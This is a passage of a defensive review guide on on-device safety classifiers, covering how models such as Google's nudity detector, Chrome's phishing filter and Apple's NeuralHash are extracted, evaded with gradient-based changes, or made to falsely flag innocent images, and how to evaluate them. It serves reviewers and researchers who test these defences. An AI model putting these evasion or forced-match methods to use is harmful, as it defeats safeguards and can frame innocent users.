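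Ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence that encrypted models are safe. If the true success rate were one in four, all ten attempts would still fail about 6% of the time. More importantly, Nayan and colleagues mostly blame apps that would not run under observation, would not start the AI feature, or required a phone number or bank account the team couldn't get. They also struggled to tell where a model began and ended in memory. None of these problems shows that encryption kept the weights secret while the model was running.

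Automation has improved too. In their review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2024 system that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 leading apps (83%). It identified the parts of each app that the model needs to run and used them to run the model for the attacker. The figure covers leading apps in general, so it isn't a success rate against encryption, but the review concludes that current encryption and obfuscation are not enough to prevent this kind of reuse. An evader who could run a guardrail on demand could privately test unlimited inputs on it, even without a clean copy of its weights.

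Unusual file formats offer less protection than they once did. One system in the same review converted 93% of 244 real models from a compact phone format into a form that researchers can analyse with gradients. Another recovered 18 common models from compiled code with 99% accuracy.

### What still stops a copier

Even so, in their July 2026 survey Huang and colleagues describe stealing models from phones as "far from trivial", because of custom encryption and private AI frameworks. An attacker with readable weights still has to know how the app prepares its inputs and what each output means, and may also be missing a component. Agyemang and colleagues obtained the network and the thresholds of Apple's US-English filter for text messages, but not the component that turns a message into the numbers the network takes as input. They had to build a stand-in, and they warn that results obtained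 with it don't measure the filter that Apple's customers use.

Several of these obstacles are smaller when the target is a guardrail. Researchers struggled to make a banking app start its face recognition, but a photo filter is meant to run whenever a photo appears, and it doesn't require a bank account. The input is usually an ordinary image or piece of text, and the output is a score or a short list of categories. A private framework could take much longer to understand, but that work may only need doing once, since the provider is unlikely to redesign its file format with every update.

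One person who copies the model can share it with everyone else. If 100 capable people each had an independent 2% chance of extracting a classifier, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, because an obstacle that stops one person may stop them all, so the true figure could be much lower. But if a provider's own engineers spend a week trying to copy the model and fail, they have tested only a small part of what the public can attempt over the product's lifetime.

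### What else leaves with the weights

Some parts of a classifier are easier to read than its weights. In their census, Agyemang and colleagues found the decision thresholds for the US-English message filter stored beside the model. A copier could calculate a score from the weights alone, but without the thresholds would have to experiment to learn which scores trigger the filter.

Labels and vocabularies often come in the same package, as Huang and colleagues point out. The labels show which kinds of content the provider distinguishes, and a missing label suggests a kind it may have overlooked. Version information can leak as well. The Apple census turned up internal identifiers that are unique to each build, and an outsider could use them to track when a model changes. Apple declined a report about the identifiers on the grounds that they don't cross a security boundary. (The researchers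 did not file a report about the readable weights, so Apple's answer says nothing about those.)

When a language model does the checking, its instructions are part of the guardrail. Willison (2024) reproduced a prompt from Apple's software that appears to belong to a safety filter for an image generator. It tells the model to label each request safe or unsafe and names 12 unsafe categories, including drugs, gore, self-harm and weapons. The trade site AppleInsider reported that Apple's prompts for tasks such as summarizing messages were visible in the first developer beta of macOS 15.1. Someone who reads such a prompt learns what the provider asked the model to look for, but not how the model will judge a borderline request.

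Word lists give away more, because a program applies them literally. In 2025 somebody published the safety rule files for Apple Intelligence, Apple's collection of AI features. According to Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the company may put terms on an "overrides list" for special handling, so that a slur in a request triggers a warning in the writing tools or prevents the user from generating a custom emoji. This fits a comment in a discussion on the forum Tildes, *decrypted apple intelligence safety filters*, whose writer thought the published files included the image generator's filters, with a variety of slurs and insults. Apple's report doesn't mention the files, so it doesn't confirm that they are the list it describes.

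A leaked list of slurs does limited harm, since most people could guess much of what is on it. A leak is more serious if it shows outsiders where the provider knows its model is weak and has not yet fixed it. Apple's list could do this, because Apple says it may add terms while it is still working on newly discovered risks in later versions of its models. The harm would be greater still if the list contained code words used by people who trade in abuse images, because publication would tell them which words to stop using.

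The provider can replace a word list much faster than it can retrain a model. A reviewer should ask about each stored item separately, because a provider that encrypts its weights may still leave the rules beside them in plain text.

### A checklist for the reviewer

1. Which parts of the classifier are on the device? The inventory should come from the shipped software and cover weights, thresholds, input preparation, labels, prompts and word lists.
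2. Can somebody get these files without owning the device, for example from a public system image or an app package?
3. If the provider encrypts the files, how does the device get the key, and where do readable weights appear when the model runs?
4. Do other products contain the same model? Agyemang and colleagues found model files for the iPad that were identical to those for the iPhone, and a supplier may have sold the model to dozens of apps. Old versions count too if they closely resemble the current one.
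5. Who has tried to copy the model, with what access and for how long? The provider should say exactly what stopped them. If the testers never got the model to run, they have not tested its protection.
6. Could an attacker make the software run the model on inputs of their choice without copying it?
7. Would the files reveal weaknesses that the provider knows about but hasn't fixed?
8. If a complete copy appeared online tomorrow, which of the provider's claims about the classifier would no longer hold?

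If a classifier runs in ordinary memory, the reviewer should assume from the day of release that a capable attacker has a working copy, along with the threshold and any rules stored beside it. Encryption, a private format or a failed extraction attempt may justify expecting a delay, but not relying on the model to stay secret. The provider can argue for a different assumption by showing either that an essential part of the classifier never reaches the device, or that readable weights never leave isolated hardware and independent testers with full control of the device have failed to extract them.

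## Measuring how the classifier performs when the attacker knows its weights

If a capable attacker has a working copy of the classifier, the next step is to measure how much prohibited content the classifier still catches after the attacker alters that content. Researchers have tested two generations of Chrome's phishing filter and nine image classifiers for phones this way, and have fooled Google's nudity detector with at least three images. None of these studies reports the detection rate under attack at a stated false-alarm rate, so a reviewer must work out what each result implies and what it leaves out.

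### What a gradient tells the attacker

During training, a program runs the model on labelled examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong each answer is. The gradient of the loss shows how to adjust each weight to make the answer less wrong. As *Breaking SafetyCore* explains, someone who has the finished model can keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the input instead. This gradient shows how to adjust each pixel to make the answer more wrong.

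The standard definition of an adversarial example limits how far the pixels may move. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that

maximizes L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here f is the classifier, L is the loss and ε is the largest change allowed to any one value. The result must also be a valid image, so no pixel can become brighter than white. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) sets ε at 8/255 in its tests of nudity detectors. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change each value by at most 8. Other studies limit the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

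A small invented classifier shows why knowing the weights helps an attacker. It multiplies each of four features by a weight, then adds the results and a constant of 0.05. An item with the values below scores 0.85, above the threshold of 0.80. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.05.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Attacker's change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
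| B | 0.80 | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.020 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.3 | +0.05 | −0.015 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.010 |

The changes lower the score by 0.07, to 0.78, and the item passes. This classifier is linear, so the gradient of its score is the list of weights, and the attacker can read from their signs which way to move each feature. An attacker who didn't know the weights might lower all four features, which would leave the score at 0.81. Of the 16 ways to raise or lower each feature by the full amount, only the one in the table gets the item through.

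An image gives the attacker far more values to change. SafetyCore's model takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. If a linear classifier gave each value a weight of size 0.0001, moving every value by 0.01 in the right direction would shift the score by about 0.15. Moving each value up or down at random by the same amount would typically shift the score by only about 0.0004, because most of the effects would cancel out. A classifier can therefore cope well with grainy or badly compressed photos and still fail against an invisible change, so a test with random noise is weak evidence of its resistance to an attacker.

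Neural networks aren't linear, so their gradient changes as the image changes. Attack programs therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

The bound makes studies comparable, but real attackers don't have to stay within it. A scammer can redesign a page completely as long as victims still believe it, and someone sending a photo can crop or recolour it. A classifier that withstands every change within the bound may still fail against changes like these.

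### Chrome's phishing filter in 2016 and 2023

Chrome's phishing filter is a rare test of a proposed remedy, because Google later added the kind of model recommended by the first researchers to crack it. *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) examined the filter when it worked much like the invented classifier above. It had 2,130 scoring rules, each with its own weight, and nearly all of them looked for one to four features, such as words on the page or parts of its address.

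Google had tried to hide the features by storing only their hashes, which nobody can directly turn back into the original text. The researchers could read the weights and identified 815 of the 1,009 features by hashing likely text and looking for matches. This gave them 1,807 complete rules (84.8%) and parts of another 196.

They then took 100 recent phishing pages and tried two approaches, adding features that lowered the score and removing features that raised it. Each approach got all 100 pages past the current version of Chrome. With one type of feature, they needed an average of only 2.2 additions per page and never more than six.

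A high score gave little protection. One imitation of a bank's login page scored 0.9986 out of 1, but adding six terms lowered its score to 0.2784, well below the threshold of 0.5. The filter added up its rules in log odds, then converted the total to a score between 0 and 1. In log odds, the page fell from about 6.6 to −1.0, or roughly 1.3 per term.

An attacker with a complete copy of a neural network can use its gradient to see how each pixel affects the score, without understanding the network's internal features. Liang and colleagues recommended deep learning as a defense, arguing that even with such a copy, nobody could work out how to change the input to get a desired effect in a network with millions of connections. Their argument would hold if the attacker had to understand the internal features.

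Some of the same researchers tested this seven years later, after Google had added a neural network that classifies a screenshot of the page. For *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Miao, Feng and colleagues collected 135 real phishing pages that the new model detected. With white-box access, they altered all 135 so that the model no longer detected them. They tested the pages in a modified version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. Only 20 of the pages also had to evade the older classifier.

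Each page took an average of 10.7 minutes to prepare on a laptop without a graphics processor. At that rate, a scammer could prepare 100 pages in about 18 hours.

The altered pages also had to look normal to a victim. The researchers showed original and altered pages to 23 computer science students for five seconds each and asked them to point out anything odd. The students correctly identified an altered area in 34.0% of their answers about altered pages, but also reported an alteration in 33.1% of those about originals. They did hardly better than guessing, even though they knew, unlike a victim, that some pages had been altered.

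Miao and colleagues tried two simple defenses. They retrained the model on 50 of the altered pages, and it caught all of the other 85. They also blurred the screenshots slightly to remove fine noise, and the original model caught 92 of the 135 altered pages (68.1%).

The researchers designed every altered page to fool the undefended model, so neither figure measures how well a defended model detects pages designed to fool it. A scammer would download the retrained model and compute new gradients, or include the blurring in the calculation. The study also gives no false-alarm rate for either defense, and a model that flagged every page would have caught the 85 pages too. Miao and colleagues describe the defenses as preliminary, expect attackers to find ways around them, and recommend regular retraining. Their work predates Chrome's on-device language model, which leaves the final verdict to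 a server.

### Phone formats and small-integer weights

Phones usually run models in compact formats that don't support gradient computation. For years, researchers therefore attacked a surrogate, a similar model that they could inspect fully, and relied on the attack also working on the phone's model. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked whether those attacks had understated the risk. Their system, REOM, converts phone models into a form that supports gradients. On nine image classifiers with public test data, the converted copies differed in accuracy from the originals by at most 1.4 percentage points.

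The nine models recognized things like fruit, birds, skin cancer and sign language. The researchers altered images that each model had classified correctly and counted how many the model then misclassified, which they call the fooling rate. They compared attacks computed on the converted copy with attacks computed on a surrogate they had trained for the same task.

The headline result is a fooling rate of 89.03% with the converted copy and 10.23% with the surrogate. It comes from one of the nine models, a recognizer of everyday objects. The surrogate attack did much worse even though it was allowed changes 100 times larger. When both attacks could make the larger changes, the white-box attack fooled the nine models on 96% to 100% of images, and the surrogate attack on 2% to 41%.

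The very small changes fooled the object recognizer on about 89% of images and the plant recognizer on 72%, but the sign-language model on only 0.6%. White-box access doesn't make every model equally fragile. A reviewer can't apply a fooling rate measured on one classifier to another, and none of the nine models tested was a guardrail.

Some developers might expect rounding to protect the weights. To save space, phone models often store each weight as a small whole number instead of a precise decimal, a technique called quantization. A whole-number calculation moves in steps and has no useful gradient. But the model can't run without knowing what its whole numbers stand for, so it also stores a scale and a zero point. The original weight is approximately

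scale × (stored number − zero point).

Suppose the invented classifier stored its weights with a scale of 0.03 and a zero point of 0. The weights 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2 would become 17, 13, −10 and 7. Converting them back gives 0.51, 0.39, −0.30 and 0.21. The values shift slightly but keep their signs, so the attacker would make the same four changes as before.

The rounding made little difference in practice either. Chrome's image model used whole numbers throughout. Miao and colleagues rebuilt it with gradients, and their version agreed with the original on all 20 pages in a trial. *Breaking SafetyCore* likewise reports no significant difference between Google's rounded model and a reconstructed one. A provider can use quantization to make a model about 75% smaller, but shouldn't list it as a protection.

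### What the SafetyCore study showed

The SafetyCore study tested the system most similar to the nudity filters that governments want on phones. The researchers had white-box access to the model that Google Messages uses to decide whether to blur a photo. They slightly changed three harmless images so that the model classified them as explicit. When they sent the images to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three and displayed its warning.

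This test used the complete app, so it showed that the changes could survive delivery and still affect the model on the receiving phone. But it showed the opposite of evasion. The researchers write that the same method would stop the app from blurring an explicit image, but they don't demonstrate this for ethical reasons. The claim is plausible because the same calculation can push a score up or down, but it is still an inference, since some images may be harder to push in one direction than the other.

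The study doesn't report how many images the researchers tried or how often the changes failed, so it gives no success rate. Even if they tried only those three, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%, at the 95% confidence level. The conclusion that an attacker can bypass the filter completely, whatever the image, therefore goes well beyond the published evidence. The researchers accept that an adversarial example may stop working when Google releases a new version.

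They also tried to reconstruct what the training images looked like, a technique called model inversion, and failed. They suspect that the images in each category were too varied to produce a typical example, and that the categories overlapped. This is mildly reassuring for a provider worried about leaking its training data, but a different method might still work.

All three researchers worked at Skyld, a French company that sells software for protecting models. Nemitz (2025) reported in *Skyld with 1.5 million euros seed* that one of them, Marie Paindavoine, founded it in 2023 and that the software guards against reverse engineering. The company benefits if developers conclude that unprotected models are dangerous, which is a good reason to discount the broad claims about Android, but not the three blurred images, which another team could check.

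Google does not appear to have replied publicly to the study. Google's support page for SafetyCore doesn't discuss altered images.

| Study | Attacker's access | Sample | Result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Weights, and 84.8% of the rules in full | 100 phishing pages | All 100 passed | Any defended version |
| Miao and colleagues | Full copy of Chrome's image model | 135 phishing pages that it had caught | All 135 passed | A new attack on the defended model |
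| Zhou and colleagues | Converted copies of nine phone models | 848 fruit images; 10,000 images for each other model | 96% to 100% fooled with the larger changes | Any guardrail |
| *Breaking SafetyCore* | Full copy of Google's nudity detector | Three harmless images shown | All three blurred | Explicit images, and how often the attack works |

The two Chrome studies give the strongest evidence about a guardrail in real use. If the 135 pages were a random sample of the pages the image model caught, the true share an attacker could get through would be at least 98% at the same confidence level.

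### Why text needs its own tests

Gradients are easiest to use on images and sound, because an attacker can change those by tiny amounts. Raising a pixel's value from 120 to 121 produces a valid image that looks the same. Text can't be changed this way, because there is no word one percent of the way from "kill" to "hill". A language model turns words into lists of numbers, and an attacker can compute gradients for those. But the ideal new numbers may not match any real word, and the nearest word may ruin the sentence. *Breaking SafetyCore* notes that researchers can often work back from the numbers to usable text, though with more difficulty.

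A fooling rate of 96% on images therefore doesn't predict a similar rate for a text guardrail. A low success rate for gradient attacks on text also wouldn't show that the guardrail was safe, because people can rephrase a request in many ways without calculating anything. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested language-model defenses with both automated attacks and human testers, and argues that a thorough evaluation should include people. In 2026, SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* reported that security researchers had bypassed the guardrails of Apple's on-device language model, and that Apple had since released protections.

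### What a sound evaluation measures

The most common mistake is to test a new defense against old attacks. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs an attack for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes how adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defenses for language models. It adds that in image research, variants of simple attacks had been defeating newly published defenses for a decade.

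The attacker's access must also match the threat model. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defenses for AI systems that browse the web. Its adaptive attacker knows how a defense works and may query it for up to ten rounds, but doesn't have its weights. That is a sensible model of an attack on a server, but it assumes too weak an attacker for an on-device classifier, where the attacker has the weights.

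The tester then has to fix the false-alarm rate before the attack begins. This means running the classifier on innocent content it hasn't seen, choosing a threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms, and keeping that threshold.

*Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) reports a result in nearly the right form. Its detector looks for explicit images while an image generator is still producing them. At a threshold that caught 95% of explicit images from adversarial prompts, it raised false alarms on 7.15% of harmless ones. Readers can compare another detector with this one at the same detection rate. But the adversarial prompts came from a prepared set, so the result doesn't measure how the detector would perform against someone working specifically to defeat it.

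A fooling rate covers only the items that the classifier caught before the attack, so the reviewer needs to convert it to a detection rate under attack. To do this, the reviewer multiplies the ordinary detection rate by one minus the fooling rate. If a classifier ordinarily catches 80% of prohibited images and the fooling rate is 85%, its detection rate under attack is 0.80 × 0.15, or 12%.

A high detection rate under attack may only mean that the attack was weak. Croce and colleagues ran several checks for this on their models for judging how similar two images look:

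- They allowed much larger changes and confirmed that the attack then always succeeded. If it hadn't, the attack itself would probably have been faulty.
- They gave the attack more steps and found that it did not do much better, which suggests that they had not stopped it too early.
- They ran a black-box attack as well and found that it did no better than the white-box one. Some defenses make the gradient useless without removing the weakness, and a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one is a sign of this.

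An evaluation should also state how much compute the attacker used. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns that experiments with a single compute budget support only limited conclusions, because many attacks succeed more often with more compute. A more useful report would give the detection rate after an hour, a day and a week of attack, and show whether it was still falling.

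### What adversarial training gains and costs

Adversarial training is the main defense that has remained effective in tests of this kind. At each training step, a program searches for the most damaging change within the bound, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered image correctly. The search is repeated as the weights change, so the training attacks keep adapting to the model, unlike in a single round of retraining on 50 old pages. The extra computation happens on the provider's computers, so a model of the same size runs no slower on the phone.

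Croce and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a widely used model that turns images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Their detector compares a new photo with 1,000 labelled images and copies the label of the closest match. They tested this detector with ordinary and adversarially trained versions of CLIP. They also tested the detector that LAION-5B's makers used to filter that large public collection of image links.

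| Detector | False alarms | Explicit images caught, unaltered | Explicit images caught, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 1.8% | 99.6% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 4.6% | 99.4% | 4.2% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 7.8% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION's detector and adversarially trained CLIP together | 10.4% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two versions of CLIP, which differ only in their training. Adversarial training raised the share of altered images caught from 4.2% to 82.8%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 4.6% to 7.8%, so the two versions aren't compared at the same false-alarm rate. On a phone with 10,000 innocent photos, the adversarially trained version would wrongly blur about 320 more of them. A stricter threshold might remove some of these false alarms, but Croce and colleagues don't report how many altered images the detector would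 then catch.

The 82.8% is also too high for an attacker who has every part of the system, because the attacker in these tests had CLIP but not the labelled images or, for LAION's detector, the small classifier that makes the final decision. A phone would have to store those too. When the attacker had full knowledge of LAION's detector, the share of explicit images the detector caught fell from 28.2% to zero. Against such an attacker, adding that detector to the adversarially trained one might not catch any more explicit images, but would still raise more false alarms.

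Results on general image recognition are less encouraging. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Thirty of the adversarially trained models were for ImageNet, a standard test with photos of 1,000 kinds of object. On average, those 30 correctly classified 73.1% of unaltered images and 46.7% of altered ones, with changes limited to 4/255. Ordinary models with the same architecture did 8.5 points better on unaltered images. The effect of adversarial training on unaltered-image accuracy ranged from a loss of more than 20 points to a gain of 0.4.

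Telling explicit photos from innocent ones may be easier than choosing among 1,000 objects, so these losses don't predict how much a nudity filter would lose. They are still a reason for a provider to publish results for an ordinary version of the same model. Bunzel found that research papers rarely do this, so readers can't tell how much the protection reduced performance.

One explanation for the loss of accuracy on ordinary images is that models rely on faint patterns that help classify those images but that an attacker can easily disturb. A model that learns to ignore these patterns becomes harder to attack but loses useful information. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews this and other explanations and still describes the tradeoff as hard to handle. The tradeoff isn't universal, though. Croce and colleagues compared how models and people judged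 which of two images looked more like a third. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP matched human judgments more often than the ordinary versions did, even on unaltered images.

Classifiers that run on phones must be small, which makes attacks harder to resist. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reviews research in which larger image-recognition networks tend to resist attacks better, although size alone doesn't solve the problem. *SORA* (2026) tested a form of adversarial training that takes little compute on a small network with 100 ImageNet categories. The network correctly classified 57.3% of unaltered images but only 18.6% of altered ones, with changes of up to 8/255. A provider that quotes a result for a large research model should repeat the test on the compressed model it ships.

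Few researchers seem to have measured how on-device models perform when the attacker knows their weights. A review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a third of the research on attacks dealt with adversarial attacks, but none of the defense papers it covered addressed them. The review didn't cover general research on adversarial training, so the gap is in testing defenses on devices rather than inventing them.

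Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered images depends on how many people will attack the classifier. Suppose that, at the same false-alarm rate, an ordinary model catches 80% of unaltered prohibited images and 5% of altered ones, while an adversarially trained model catches 70% and 45%. The adversarially trained model then catches more prohibited images overall only if attackers have altered more than one in five of them. For a filter aimed at children who might switch it off but won't compute gradients, the share could well be lower. For a phishing filter, it could start lower and rise far above one in five once somebody begins selling pages that evade the filter.

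## Checking whether innocent content can be made to trigger the filter

An attacker who can lower a prohibited image's score can often raise an innocent one's, as the SafetyCore researchers did with three harmless photos. The resulting false alarm harms another user, who has done nothing wrong and may not notice anything odd about the image. The detection rate under attack doesn't measure this risk, so a threat model needs a separate test for it.

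The harm from a false alarm depends on what the filter triggers, as two features that Apple (2021) planned show. One was an early version of Communication Safety, which would warn a child before showing an explicit image. If somebody altered an innocent picture to trigger the warning, a teenager who tapped through would see a picture that wasn't explicit. The parents of a child under 13 might also get a notification, but they could open the photo and see the mistake. The other feature would have compared photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, with known child abuse images. A match could lead Apple to close the account and refer it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which works with the police. The harm from a filter that blocks messages falls between these two. Nobody is accused, but an attacker could stop people from sharing a news photo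 by making the filter misclassify it.

The iCloud feature relied on an algorithm called NeuralHash. Apple never launched the feature, but outsiders extracted the algorithm from Apple's software and tested it.

### How NeuralHash compares photos

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image that should stay the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes or compresses the image. A service can use these hashes to look for known abuse images without storing the images themselves. The comparison only detects matches to known images, unlike a nudity classifier, which labels photos by their content. Apple stressed that NeuralHash was not a classifier and was not trained on abuse images, but it did use a neural network, so an attacker with a copy can compute gradients for it.

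Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe the calculation. The network turns a photo into a list of 128 numbers, z, that represents its visual features. The software then combines z with 96 fixed lists of weights, b₁ to b₉₆, to produce 96 bits:

bit i is 1 if bᵢ · z > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. Each list of weights defines a boundary, and the bit records which side of it the photo falls on. A made-up example with two features and three boundaries shows how this works.

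| Photo | Features | Sum with weights (1, 0) | Sum with weights (0, 1) | Sum with weights (1, 1) | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.60, −0.20) | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 101 |
| Compressed copy | (0.55, −0.15) | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.40 | 101 |
| Altered copy | (0.55, 0.02) | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 111 |

NeuralHash treated two photos as a match only if all 96 bits of their hashes agreed. Someone trying to hide an image therefore needs to change only one bit of its hash. Making an unrelated photo trigger a match is harder, because all 96 bits must agree with those of a flagged image. Some other systems, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also accept hashes that are close but not identical.

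### From a match to a report

In Apple's design, the phone would compare each photo with an encrypted list of hashes before uploading it, but the encryption would hide the result from the phone. Only after an account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches, could Apple's servers read the results and get a low-resolution copy of each matching photo. A second perceptual hash, which Apple would keep secret on its servers, would check these copies, and a human reviewer would look at them before Apple reported anyone. The blog Educated Guesswork quotes Apple's explanation that the second hash was meant to reject innocent images altered to match NeuralHash.

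Apple based the threshold on how often accidental matches occur. When it compared 100 million innocent photos with NCMEC's hashes, three matched. It then assumed a worst case of one in a million, about 33 times the measured rate, and chose a threshold meant to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any account below one in a trillion. That target is plausible for accidental matches. If they were independent and occurred once in a million photos, an account would need more than five million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

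Apple's test on adult pornography was much smaller. None of about 500,000 images matched, but a test of that size would produce no matches about 5% of the time even if the true match rate were six in a million. The test therefore couldn't confirm the assumed rate of one in a million for these images, which might be the legal images a reviewer would find hardest to judge.

The one-in-a-trillion figure also doesn't apply to an attack. Thirty images that somebody has altered to match are not 30 independent accidents.

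### How often researchers could force a match

*Bugs in our Pockets* reports that outsiders took barely two weeks to reverse engineer the version of NeuralHash in iOS 14. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous users had created images that matched chosen targets.

Struppek and colleagues measured how often this works. They extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and built a stand-in for the list of abuse images from 20,580 photos of dogs. They then altered 10,000 ordinary photos, trying to make each one match the dog photo whose hash was already closest, and succeeded with 90.81%. On a standard similarity measure where 1 means identical, the altered photos averaged 0.96 against the originals. Most had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

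At that success rate, an attacker would need to alter about 33 photos to get 30 matches. The attacker would also need to know hashes on the real list, which phones would store only in encrypted form. Struppek and colleagues point out that a government might have access to the list, and that someone who possessed abuse images could compute their hashes and expect some to be on it.

The altered photos must then reach the victim's iCloud library. The 2024 edition of *Bugs in our Pockets* notes that WhatsApp saved received pictures to the phone's photo collection by default, so a victim could upload them without noticing.

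Struppek and colleagues didn't test the second hash or the human review, so the 90.81% figure isn't the chance of framing somebody. *Bugs in our Pockets* warns that a change that confuses one perceptual hash will probably confuse others, but that warning concerns evasion, where each hash only has to change. To force a match, an attacker would have to produce the right value under a second hash they had never seen, which is probably much harder. A reviewer should also reject an ordinary holiday photo. If both checks worked, the victim would avoid a false report, although a stranger might still have looked at their private photos.

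An end-to-end encrypted messaging service could not easily copy this protection because, as Struppek and colleagues note, a second check on the server requires the provider to be able to see the image.

### Why looser matching doesn't solve evasion

Hiding an image from NeuralHash was easier than forcing a match. When Struppek and colleagues could alter any pixel, they changed the hashes of all 10,000 test images. This took about five rounds of adjustment per image, compared with about 1,190 to force a match. When they tried to alter as few pixels as possible, they changed the hashes of 98.21% of the images and altered an average of 21.5 pixels.

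An attempt counted as successful if even one bit changed, which is enough to defeat exact matching. A system that also accepted close matches would catch some of these images. But the attack could also change more than half the bits in every image while keeping the results much like the originals. Some ordinary photo edits changed over a third of the bits on average, while moderate compression changed only about 2%.

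Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five perceptual hashes, including Facebook's PDQ but not NeuralHash, with three thresholds for how close a match had to be. With only black-box access, they altered more than 99.9% of images so that the new versions no longer matched the originals, even at the loosest thresholds. To measure how looser matching affects false positives, they also estimated how many innocent images each system would flag if it checked the 4.5 billion images that WhatsApp users shared daily in 2017 against a list of 100,000.

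| Perceptual hash | False alarms a day, strictest threshold | Middle threshold | Loosest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
| pHash, continuous version | 18 million | 179 million | 660 million |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |
| aHash | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion |

Three of the five would wrongly flag more than a billion images a day at the loosest threshold. A longer list causes more false alarms. With 500,000 entries, PDQ's false-alarm rate at its strictest threshold was 0.11%, or about 5 million images a day.

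These estimates show that a provider can't simply loosen the matching until altered images stop getting through. The estimates don't apply to NeuralHash, which had a far lower accidental error rate in Apple's own test.

Requiring several matches before acting on an account may not help either. Jain and colleagues modelled two kinds of user who each send 1,000 images. One sends only innocent images, while the other includes 100 illegal ones altered to avoid detection. The two were about equally likely to reach any given number of flags, because the system was about as likely to flag an innocent image as an altered illegal one.

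### How a small false-alarm rate grows with daily volume

The number of false alarms depends mostly on how much innocent content the filter checks. The share of alarms that are correct is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of content that is prohibited, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose a service handles 4.5 billion images a day, one in a million is prohibited, and the filter catches 80% of those. It would catch 3,600 of the 4,500 prohibited images.

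| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5 million | 0.08% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45,000 | 7% |
| 1 in a million (Apple's assumption) | 4,500 | 44% |
| 3 in 100 million (Apple's measurement) | 135 | 96% |

At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about one alarm in 1,250 would be correct. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each alarm, the service would need about 1,560 people working eight-hour shifts every day. At the 1% ceiling that Nash mentioned for the proposed British filter, there would be 45 million false alarms a day. That filter would block images on the device without reporting them, so false alarms would burden users instead of reviewers.

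The bottom two rows come from a system that looks for copies of known images. A reviewer shouldn't expect such low rates from a classifier that has to judge new images.

An attacker can deliberately add to these totals. *Bugs in our Pockets* suggests that protesters, or people who distribute abuse images, could flood Apple's system with forced matches. If 10,000 people in the example above each sent 100 altered images in a day, they would add a million false alarms. At the one-in-a-million rate, the share of correct alarms would then fall from 44% to about 0.4%.

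A provider should therefore report the false-alarm rate on unaltered innocent content, along with the expected daily volume, and the share of innocent items that an attacker with a copy of the model can turn into false alarms. It should measure the second figure both at the model and after any later checks.

### What hashes reveal, and a proposed defence

A hash also contains some information about its source image. Struppek and colleagues trained a network to guess what a photo showed from its NeuralHash alone. It chose the right one of 1,000 categories 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Such guesses reveal little about any one photo, but someone with many hashes from the same phone might learn what kinds of photos its owner keeps. The risk is greatest if a system sends readable hashes to a server. Apple's encryption was meant to prevent its servers from learning anything about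 photos that didn't match.

The list of prohibited images can leak information too. *Bugs in our Pockets* cites work that turned PhotoDNA hashes into 26×26-pixel thumbnails, some of which showed an identifiable person. For abuse victims, this would be a further violation. NeuralHash appeared much less vulnerable because its hashes are shorter.

Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH*, found that when they gradually blended one photo into another, the hash changed roughly in proportion to the blend. An attacker could use this pattern to predict hashes without knowing the weights. Bhatia and Meng used it to create images whose hashes matched a target hash on roughly 80% of the bits, compared with 50% by chance, but they didn't produce an exact match.

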